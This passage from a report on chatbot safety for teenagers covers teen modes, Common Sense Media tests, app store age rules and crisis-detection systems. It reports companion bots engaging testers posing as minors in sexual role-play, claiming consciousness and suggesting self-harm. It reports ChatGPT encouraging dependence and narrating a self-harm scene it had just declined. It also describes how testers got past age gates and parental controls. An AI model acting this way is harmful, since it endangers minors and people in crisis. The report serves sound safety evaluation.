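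Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* accepted the need for safeguards but thought the restrictions were too broad. They said that teenagers used companions mainly for comfort, creativity and getting through difficult times, and that companies were removing all of this to deal with a sexual risk. In another account from the study, however, a user told a chatbot during a role-play that they were under age, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact in the story. These reactions don't show whether the ban helped, since people who post about losing a companion are likely to be those who were most attached to it.

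### ChatGPT for Teens and the other labs' rules

OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT, but in a restricted version. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced this version on 18 August. Users get it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. Adults placed in it by mistake can leave by verifying their age through Persona.

The largest change on paper is that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said the model also "shouldn't call itself a friend". The ban on sexual or violent role-play with under-18s now covers first-person scenes even when they are not graphic. The teen version also reduces exposure to gore, risky viral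 challenges and content that promotes extreme beauty standards.

Other features help with schoolwork and manage time spent on ChatGPT. Study Mode guides a student through a problem with questions and hints, and parents can set Study Hours, during which it is on by default. During Quiet Hours, the teenager can't use ChatGPT at all. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents who link their account to their child's can manage some of these settings and receive alerts about certain dangers. Axios expected the launch to revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all (*OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

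Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. In December 2025 the company said users had to confirm at sign-up that they were 18 or over. Its classifiers flagged conversations in which a user gave a younger age, and it disabled accounts it confirmed as belonging to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect less direct signs of a user's age. A teenager who never mentions their age can go unnoticed unless that new classifier works well.

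Google allows even younger children to use Gemini, with one version for under-13s and another with protections for teenagers. In August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant. Meta and Character.AI both tried to make their characters safer before deciding, within three months of each other, to withdraw them from teenagers.

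### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media has tested both kinds of product. Its testers imitate how young people use them, with single questions and longer conversations. It then rates the risk on a five-level scale from "minimal" to "unacceptable".

For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps. Testers easily got past the age gates and Character.AI's guardrails for teenagers. The companions then engaged in any sexual act the testers wanted, including choking and bondage. Some suggested that users harm themselves or other people. The companions also routinely claimed to be real and conscious, despite disclaimers. Common Sense Media rated the apps unacceptable for anyone under 18 and asked developers to use age checks stronger than self-declaration. Persistent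 testers obtained these responses, so the results don't show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter them.

Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, was more systematic. Testers ran about half of their 4,000 prompts before the teen version launched in August and half after, mostly on accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17. They repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts so they could see what the teen version had changed.

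The launch changed little about ChatGPT's manner. Most of its replies to 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up were functionally identical before and after the launch. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused requests for romantic or sexual role-play, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner. In another exchange, it declined to role-play someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

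Teenagers could also get around the tools meant for parents. They could leave Study Mode by deleting a short prefix from the message and avoid Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT gave reminders about homework in 91% of the relevant tests, but then completed the assignment in all 80 of those tests. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of tests. Nearly 2,000 prompts produced only two reminders to take a break.

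The assessment also tested age prediction. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then behaved like much younger users for seven days. They sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, puberty, summer camps and needing a parent's permission, and some stated outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

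This would be unlikely if the system missed only 12% of minors. If each account had an independent 12% chance of being missed, the chance of missing even three in a row would be about one in 580. The test accounts may have differed from a real child's in ways that mattered, such as having only a week of history, and OpenAI has not said how long a prediction takes. But the system also failed to act when users said they were 13, which is better evidence of age than any pattern of activity. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that people who state an age between 13 and 17 would get the teen version automatically.

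OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, and it stood by its conclusions. Even if OpenAI is right about the alerts, its objection does not explain the friendly language, the completed homework or the 19-year-olds' accounts, none of which depended on a link to a parent.

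The comparison has other limits. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen version may not explain every difference. The testers did not try voice or image generation, and Common Sense Media did not measure how closely its reviewers agreed. Its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, takes money from the makers of some products it evaluates, and ABC News reports that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media. This funding makes a bias against OpenAI seem less likely, although the group also campaigns for stricter rules.

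The table gives the group's most recent ratings for the products compared here. Most come from Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* pages. The Google Search rating comes from a July 2026 assessment described in *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*, an article by CSBA, California's school boards association.

| Product | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar companion apps | Unacceptable |
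| ChatGPT, including the teen version | Unacceptable |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable |
| Grok | Unacceptable |
| AI features in Google Search | Unacceptable |
| Gemini for under-13s and Gemini with teen protections | High |
| Claude | Moderate |

Common Sense Media rated both the companion apps and ChatGPT "unacceptable", but for very different reasons. The companion apps produced sexual role-play and dangerous advice. ChatGPT got the rating mainly because it too often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to help, a kind of failure that Common Sense Media treats as decisive. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or sexual role-play in the October tests. Claude got a better rating, but in November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) judged Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for teenagers' mental health support.

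### Exclusion or a restricted version

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Fowler (2026) makes the same case on the group's behalf in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Their main argument is that a weak teen version may be worse than none because it reassures parents. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one, and that parents would have no way of noticing.

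Excluding minors from open-ended chat with characters seems right. Character.AI first tried a restricted version, and concluded that the conversations themselves might harm teenagers even with perfect filters. A ban on that one format affects relatively few children, and they can still use the stories and videos. But some may move to apps with weaker safeguards, and at least three such apps had no robust age check in 2025.

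The same ban would have much greater drawbacks at ChatGPT, the chatbot that children aged 9 to 17 mentioned most often in the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 census. It would also work badly with OpenAI's current age checks, because teenagers who gave their true age would lose access, while those who lied would get the adult version, with no parental controls. A restricted version gives teenagers less reason to lie, but this argument holds only if that version is noticeably safer than the adult one. The October tests suggest that it isn't yet.

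Common Sense Media also recommends treating every user as a minor until they verify that they are an adult. This would largely remove the predictor's errors, since children it failed to identify would still get the protections. In the invented example, however, 90 million adults would have to choose between using the teen version and showing their face or passport. Many adults could accept the teen version of an assistant and never verify their age, but nearly every adult customer of a companion app that reserves open-ended chat for adults would have to prove theirs.

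## What the app stores require

A company that wants to offer its chatbot as a phone app usually has to meet the requirements of Apple's App Store or Google Play. Both stores have content rules, require an age rating for every app, and have begun telling developers users' approximate ages. The stores don't see users' conversations with the chatbot, so they rely heavily on what the company tells them.

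### How a chatbot gets its age rating

Apple generates an app's age rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire about what the app contains and how often, according to Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*. The possible ratings are 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+. The last three replaced 12+ and 17+ in July 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). Developers can choose a higher rating if their own policy sets a higher minimum age, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Apple overhauls App Store age ratings with new categories*. Google Play also uses a questionnaire, and the International Age Rating Coalition, a body run by several countries' ratings boards, converts the answers into a rating for each region.

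In March 2023, Apple seemed to be heading for a simpler rule: a 17+ rating for apps that generate text with AI. Microsoft's Bing app, which included a chatbot, had an age limit of 17 on the App Store but not on Google Play, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023). Another developer, Blix, complained that Apple did not apply the limit to similar apps.

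Apple's current questionnaire has no category for chatbots as such, but its "Dating and Relationships" category covers many companion apps. Apple added the category on 16 November 2026, according to *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, its running page of notices to developers. The category includes any "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content", and an app that declares such content gets a rating of at least 18+. Developers have to answer the question for every app by 12 January 2027.

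The change closes a gap in Apple's definitions. Apple counts "erotic or sensual dialog" as non-explicit sexual content, which gets an app rated 13+ if it is infrequent and 18+ if it is frequent. A reviewer can judge frequency in a game with a fixed script, but in a companion app it depends on what each user asks for. The new question covers only whether the companion produces such dialog at all.

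The table applies Apple's definitions to seven products. The ratings in the last column are inferences, and the rating an app displays may differ because it depends on the company's answers.

| Product | Company's minimum age | Rating that Apple's definitions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chat, lower for stories and videos | 18+ if any character is romantic |
| Replika | 18 | 18+ |
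| Chai | 18 | 18+ |
| Nomi | 18 | 18+ |
| ChatGPT | 13 | 13+ or 16+ |
| Claude | 18 | 13+ or 16+, unless Anthropic chooses 18+ |
| Gemini | None, with a separate version for under-13s | 13+ or 16+ |

The assistants' ratings depend largely on how often they give medical information, with 13+ for infrequent and 16+ for frequent. Given how many people ask chatbots about their health, 16+ seems more accurate, although it would be three years above OpenAI's minimum age.

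A rating also applies to the whole app. Grok would need an 18+ rating as long as it includes a flirtatious companion such as Ani, even for people who only want help with homework. An 18+ rating for Character.AI would also cover the stories the company still offers to teenagers.

### Rules on sexual content

As of April 2026, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material", meaning explicit descriptions or displays intended to arouse. A companion in an app rated 18+ can therefore flirt and have non-explicit sexual conversations, but explicit role-play is not allowed at any rating.

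Google Play's rule is broader. Its *Inappropriate Content* policy prohibits any content or service "intended to be sexually gratifying". It allows nudity with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, and book and video catalogues in which sexual titles are a small minority. Google's guidance on AI apps also lists generative AI applications "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" as a violation. Because of the word "primarily", a companion company could argue that it sells friendship and that sex is incidental, but the general ban still applies to the sexual content.

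Neither ban has an exception for verified adults, so the adult mode that OpenAI has repeatedly postponed could violate them in its phone apps even if its age checks worked perfectly. Apple does let apps show some "NSFW" material that users have made on a web-based service, if it is incidental and hidden until the user turns it on through the company's website. An erotic story written by ChatGPT may not qualify, because the model wrote it.

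### User-made characters and AI-generated replies

Apple requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, let people report it, respond to reports promptly, let users block abusive accounts, and publish contact details. These rules fit a catalogue of user-written characters better than they fit the conversations, because blocking the person who wrote a character doesn't correct the model that plays it. In late 2025 Apple added a rule that apps built around users' creations must identify content that exceeds the app's age rating and restrict it by "verified or declared age", which allows a company to rely on the date of birth a user enters.

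Google's separate chatbot policy, *AI-Generated Content*, covers apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Developers must prevent the chatbot from generating prohibited material, including content that exploits children, and must let users report an offensive reply without leaving the app. Google's guidance also lists content that encourages self-harm as a violation. The policy lets developers choose how to prevent prohibited material and does not specifically require an output filter, which Chub AI did not have in 2025.

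Another Apple rule affects companion companies more than labs. Since late 2025, Apple's guidelines have specified that an app must disclose when it shares personal data with "third-party AI" and get the user's explicit permission first. A companion company therefore needs permission to send users' chats to an outside developer's model, whereas a lab that runs its own model doesn't share the data in this way.

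Apple tightened its enforcement rules twice in 2026. In June it said it will ask developers to remove any prohibited content it finds and provide a plan for doing better, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple may take an app down until it improves, or remove it immediately if the violation is egregious or repeated. In the autumn Apple extended its moderation rules explicitly to non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. It also restated its ban on apps that reveal harmful features only after passing review.

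According to MacRumors, Apple had threatened to remove Grok under the rule on user-generated content. A threat like that could matter more to Nomi or Chai than to xAI, because a small company may have few other ways to reach customers. Apple reports that in the previous year it blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. It does not say how many of these involved chatbots, so the totals are weak evidence of how strictly it treats companion apps. The best-documented changes at companion companies, such as Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia, followed questions from regulators rather than action by the stores.

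### What the stores tell an app about a user's age

Apple and Google can also pass a user's age range to an app, so the app's company doesn't have to handle passports or selfies. This could help a firm as small as Nomi considerably. Apple's tool, the Declared Age Range API, is available worldwide on recent versions of its operating systems.

Google's version, Play Age Signals, lets an app ask Google Play for the user's age range. Play can show a prompt asking the user to share it. If the user agrees, or local law makes sharing mandatory, the app receives one of four ranges by default (0–12, 13–15, 16–17 or 18+) and must decide how to use it. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* dates the first live signals to 17 March 2026, in Brazil. Google planned to add Australia and Canada by mid-August and the rest of the world later in the year, according to MLex's *Google Play rolls out age-range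 tools to Australia, Canada* (2026).

The age range is only as reliable as the store's own information. In May 2026, Google told developers whether it had verified a user's age (for instance with an identity document, a credit card or a face scan) or whether the user or a parent had only declared it. In Brazil, every age it passed on was declared, so a false date of birth would give wrong information to every app that requested the range.

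Users can also decline to share their age range with an individual app, and parents can switch sharing off, Android Authority reported. A companion company could treat everyone who declines as a minor, but it would lose some adult customers, and Google does not require it to use the age signals.

Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) introduced a requirement in October 2025 that gambling and dating apps block minors, and Google's *Policy Deadlines* gives 26 August 2026 as the date it was extended to anonymous and random chat apps. Google's *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality* does not mention AI companions, so dating apps have to block minors but AI girlfriend apps do not. Apple puts both in the same 18+ category, which makes more sense if the aim is to protect children from sexual or romantic conversations. Companion companies can still choose to use Google's "Restrict Minor Access"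 tool.

### State laws that make the stores check

Texas, Utah and Louisiana have passed laws that require app stores to verify users' ages, get a parent's approval for minors, and give developers the user's age range. The Texas law, SB 2420, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal district court blocked it. A later ruling lifted the block. Apple began applying the law to new accounts in Texas on 4 June, and Google started sending age signals for eligible accounts created there after 28 May.

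The status of the other two laws is less clear. In April 2026, Google expected Utah's to take effect on 7 May and Louisiana's on 1 July. On 20 July, Google still listed live signals only for Brazil and Texas on its developer page and promised updates on other states.

In Texas, a parent has to approve a minor's downloads and purchases, as well as any "significant change" to an app, and can later withdraw that approval. The law still allows teenagers to use companion apps if a parent agrees. The developer decides what counts as a significant change, so a company that added romantic characters to a homework app might have to judge whether to ask parents again. If a parent rejects a change, Google leaves the app enabled and passes the refusal to the developer, which has to act on it.

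The stores are applying the law to new accounts, so a 15-year-old with an older account may go years without an age check. This will matter less as people open new accounts, but for now the checks miss many teenagers who already use chatbots.

Apple and Google have raised privacy concerns about these laws. Apple objects that people would have to hand over sensitive information just to download a weather or sports scores app. This is a reasonable objection to checking everyone, but a weaker one to checking only people who want an app for adults. The narrower approach requires accurate ratings, though, because a companion app rated 13+ wouldn't trigger the check.

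### Where the stores' control is weak

The app store ratings that companion companies relied on in 2025 were a poor safeguard. eSafety pointed out that Apple's age check applied only when a parent had turned on parental controls. Without those controls, a child could download an adults-only companion like any other app.

On 24 February 2026 Apple began blocking downloads of 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore unless it had confirmed that the user was an adult, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026). Australia's codes gave the stores until 9 September to assess their risks and work out their obligations, which include age checks for adult apps. Apple's new check is much stronger than the old one, but it happens at download, so it does not establish who uses the phone later. It also applies only to apps rated 18+, and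 a companion app whose developer has not yet answered the new question about romance could still have a lower rating.

In the European Union and Japan, iPhone owners can also install apps from marketplaces other than the App Store, and Apple applies only part of its guidelines to those apps. The April 2026 guidelines applied the rule on restricting users' creations by age to them, but not the ban on pornographic material. Under Apple's rating definitions, an app with graphic sexual content can't appear on the App Store but may appear on another marketplace or a website.

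The web is the larger gap, because the stores' rules do not apply to websites. Apple recommends the "open Internet" to developers whose ideas do not fit its guidelines. Chub AI's catalogue is available through a browser, so an Apple or Google ban would not shut down the service, and a store's age signal would not reach the site. A child whose phone blocks an 18+ companion app may still be able to open the same company's website, where the only age check is whatever the company has chosen to build.

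## What happens when a user is in crisis

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has usually broken no rule. Most of the filters described so far block prohibited material, and blocking this message would leave the person without an answer. A company therefore needs a separate process to detect that the user may be at risk, reply safely, refer them to a helpline or other support, and in serious cases bring in another person.

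### How common these conversations are

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025), so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users.

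Small errors in detection could change these numbers a lot, because OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. If its system hypothetically flagged 5 in every 10,000 users by mistake, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system must also miss some people who only hint at their thoughts. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

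Far more people talk to chatbots about less urgent problems. In November 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had used chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026). In eSafety's Australian survey, 20% of the children who had used an assistant or companion had asked it for advice about their mental health or wellbeing.

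Children often don't tell a chatbot how they feel, so a system that looks for distress in their messages can miss it. Of children who had felt upset, worried or otherwise negative because of a chatbot, only 10% said they told it so every time or most times.

The companion companies told eSafety how many user reports about self-harm they had confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025. Character.AI confirmed 642, Chai 28 and Nomi two. These counts can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate because they cover material that broke the rules, and people in crisis have little reason to report their own conversations.

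### Ways to detect a disclosure

The simplest method is a keyword list, which triggers a fixed response when a message contains a listed term. A list is cheap to run and works the same way on the thousandth message as on the first, but it misses people who avoid the obvious words.

Teenagers often avoid ordinary terms for suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes tests that imitate how adolescents talk about it, with indirect language, a relaxed tone and details that come out gradually. In one test scenario, a teenage girl speaks of wanting to join her AI friends in eternity, which a list of ordinary terms would probably not match.

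A classifier can do better because it learns from examples of how people express distress, but it still makes mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

A company can also leave crisis detection to the main model, which writes the replies. This model has the advantage of reading the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, but the company then has no independent check. If fine-tuning has made the model too agreeable, that fault can affect both whether it recognizes a crisis and how it replies.

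Some companies switch the conversation to a different model after detecting a risk. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some chats with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. A substitute model is especially useful in a companion app, because it doesn't need the fine-tuning that makes the companion flirtatious or compliant. But something else still has to detect the crisis, and a sudden change of voice could feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in a companion.

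### What the companion companies did

The table summarises what the four companies reported to eSafety about July to September 2025.

| Company | How it detected a crisis | What the user received |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | A list of terms for all users, plus a classifier on replies to under-18s | Directions to support |
| Chai | A classifier that assessed the user's intent | A reply from a substitute model |
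| Nomi | Mainly the main model's own training | Whatever the model wrote |
| Chub AI | No detection | Whatever the model wrote |

Character.AI had the most complete system, but adults got less of it. It ran self-harm classifiers on prompts to all its models, but said that a match with its list of terms triggered a referral. For under-18s, it also ran a classifier on the chatbot's replies, which could catch a conversation where the character began to talk about self-harm even if the user had said nothing on the list. Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to minors, so the chat covered by the stronger referral system no longer exists. It is unclear from the company's answers whether adults now have the same protection.

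eSafety had asked about sentiment analysis, which assesses whether text expresses a positive, negative or neutral feeling. None of the four used it. Character.AI said it was developing such a mechanism to detect negative emotional cues and intervene in a crisis, and eSafety lists this among the improvements that companies had made or planned since the notices.

Chai rejected sentiment analysis as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". This is a fair objection to a simple mood score, because a tragic scene is full of negative sentiment even if its writer is well, and somebody at serious risk may write calmly. Chai instead used a classifier that tried to identify the goal of the conversation. eSafety's preferred form of sentiment analysis also uses language models that can interpret context and intent, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Neither Chai nor eSafety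 published evidence of how many crises the classifier caught.

eSafety and Chai also disagree about what happened after Chai detected self-harm in a user's prompts. eSafety found that Chai did not direct these users to support, while Chai said that its substitute model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Timing may explain the difference, because Chai also told eSafety that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm, and it later reported redirecting some prompts in real time. Or the substitute model may have written something supportive without naming a service the user could contact. eSafety did not test the app, so its report can't resolve the disagreement.

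Nomi did not check prompts to its proprietary model for self-harm or direct users to help. It argued that a large language model learns to detect a user's feelings during training, and that a properly trained one responds more "intuitively and empathetically" to distress. This may be true of a good model, but if the model misread a message, the rest of the product was unlikely to catch the mistake.

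Companies that design their detection around prohibited content risk treating a user in crisis as someone breaking the rules. When Nomi detected a prompt for an image that could contain self-harm, it advised the user to stop. That reply is appropriate for someone trying to generate prohibited images, but the same person may also need help. Chai's substitute model likewise made clear that a flagged message was inappropriate for the service.

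Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia protects Australians but changes nothing for users elsewhere. Nomi told eSafety that it had improved or intended to improve its detection of self-harm material.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic respond

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to direct the user to a crisis helpline. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the model's October 2025 update by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising the company.

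OpenAI estimated that the update and other safeguards led to a 65% drop in how often replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards in actual use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, its automatic grader rated 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies as meeting those standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

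These results are good evidence of improvement, but they measure compliance with OpenAI's own standards. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Some disagreement is inevitable in this field, but it means a different panel could have judged many of these replies differently.

Anthropic trains Claude to respond with care to users in crisis and suggest human support. On Claude.ai, it also runs a separate classifier on the conversation. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner offers help from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The banner does not depend on Claude's judgement, so a user can see it even if Claude's reply is poor.

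The banner can also lead to a safety plan, which is a short guide that lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says users can make one in about five minutes with Koko, a nonprofit that offers free mental health tools. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the Claude conversation.

Anthropic also publishes specific faults in its models' replies. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September and since followed by version 5.2, reviewers found the model more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It also avoided promising that a call to a crisis line would never involve the emergency services. But it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm could bring relief, or validated users' fears about seeking help.

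Those remarks appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people, so the replies would have passed a simple test for a helpline number. Anthropic still considered the remarks undesirable and changed the instructions on claude.ai, but this only partly solved the problem.

### Bringing in another person

A referral leaves the next step to the user. OpenAI can also alert someone else in two ways. It can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to nominate a friend, relative or caregiver to receive alerts through a feature called Trusted Contact.

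OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automatic monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the case, with the aim of doing so in under an hour.
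4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in.

The message gives the general reason but no quotations or transcript. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The main weakness is that the user has to set it up before a crisis, and a very isolated person may have nobody to name. An hour can also be a long time in an emergency, so ChatGPT still encourages users to contact a helpline or emergency services themselves.

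Human review is possible partly because it covers few cases. If reviewers had to examine all 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, they would face more than 7,000 cases an hour, day and night. At the same rate, 18,000 of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or more than 1,100 for each of the 16 moderators it reported in 2025. The rate on companion apps may be quite different, but even a much lower one would require more staff than Nomi or Chub AI had.

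Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, automatic detection triggers the banner but does not lead to staff contacting a friend or relative. The protocol also calls for staff to assess concerns that arrive in other ways, such as a report from another person, and to consider how specific and imminent the risk is.

### False alarms and privacy

The right detection threshold depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary banner takes a few seconds of the user's time, and Anthropic says it would rather offer support when it isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. After a banner appears, it does not return for about two hours. This avoids nagging, but someone whose condition worsens in that time has to rely on Claude's reply or find the helpline again.

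A false alert to a parent or friend does much more harm, because it can reveal something private, frighten the recipient and make the user unwilling to mention the subject again. The parent who receives a teenager's alert may also be part of the problem. OpenAI's human review should reduce these mistakes, but it lets employees or contractors see sensitive information that the user may have thought was private. Adults choose whether to enrol and whom to name, while a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent has linked an account.

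OpenAI has also begun carrying information about risk from one conversation to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes in rare, high-risk situations. The notes are meant to help ChatGPT recognise that a harmless-looking question may mean something different when the person asking it disclosed a crisis the day before.

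OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in a later, unrelated conversation. The summaries did not seem to make ordinary conversations worse, since users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

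### Tests on both kinds of product

The most useful direct comparison is *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash et al., *JAMA Network Open*, 2025). It tested 25 of the most-visited consumer chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general-purpose assistants, and excluded chatbots that had pornographic content or were designed for mental health.

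One researcher posed as a teenager in three situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The prompts came from cases used in medical education and were the same for every chatbot. Two paediatricians rated the resulting 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each. The table shows the share of conversations that got the top rating or, for the last two questions, a "yes".

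| Measure | Companions (45 conversations) | Assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Understandable | 71.1% | 96.7% |
| Clinically appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to specific resources | 11.1% | 73.3% |

The companions did worse than the assistants on every measure, including empathy, which is much of what companion companies sell. The gap in referrals was the largest relative to the assistants' score. The companions recognised the need for further care in 18 conversations but gave a specific referral in only five, so in at least 13 they recognised the need without giving a referral. The assistants recognised the need in 27 and gave a referral in 22. Better detection alone would therefore not have ensured referrals from either kind of product.

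All 10 assistants had a written policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions. Nine of the companions had a minimum age of 18, so the simulated teenager should not have been using them, but age checks on such apps were weak enough that real teenagers could use them.

The study's three conversations with each chatbot are too few to establish how reliable that chatbot is, and its group averages may hide a good companion or a poor assistant. The paediatricians did not know the chatbots' names, but they may have guessed the type when a reply stayed in character. Brewster said in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that it was hard to generalise about quality because nobody had compared the replies with those of clinicians.

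The results are also old, because Brewster and colleagues finished their analysis on 1 July 2025, before OpenAI's October update and Character.AI's removal of minors from open-ended chat. The size of the gap is strong evidence that companion chatbots had weaker crisis safeguards in early 2025, but it isn't strong evidence that the gap is the same today.

More recent tests suggest that referrals are still a problem. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. The 2026 review of youth tests found large improvements in replies to explicit statements, and in some tests most chatbots gave crisis resources. But it also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time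 to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

Common Sense Media (2025) found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs", signs of a mental health crisis that a user gives during a conversation. The chatbots often looked for a medical explanation or followed an irrelevant detail, then continued with general advice. Because Google's Gemini was among them, the weakness extends beyond the labs whose crisis systems are described here.

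Claude did better in a later test by Common Sense Media (2026), which used accounts representing 13-to-17-year-olds. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. The group still advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support, and said that an assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to other help. ChatGPT missed referrals in the testing behind the group's October 2026 rating, a year after OpenAI reported its improvements.

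All these tests use simulated users. eSafety's survey offers some evidence from real users, though it relies on children's own accounts. Of the children who had used an assistant or companion, 3% said it had suggested that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. The figure combines both kinds of product and covers more than self-harm.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

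A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it. At the start of a chat, its standing instructions make up most of that text. After several hours, they may be a tiny part of it, and the model's own earlier replies serve as examples for the next one. If those replies have gradually become more accommodating, the next is likely to be accommodating too.

Anthropic tested whether its models can recover from bad replies earlier in a conversation. It took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through its feedback button, and had newer Claude models continue them. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, and some were bad. A model reads those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.1 replied appropriately in only 36% of these tests, compared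 with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an app may drop or condense old messages, including the one in which the user disclosed a crisis. A new chat can start with no record of that disclosure. A classifier that reads one message at a time never has the earlier messages for context, so it may miss a crisis that develops gradually, with no single message that looks dangerous.

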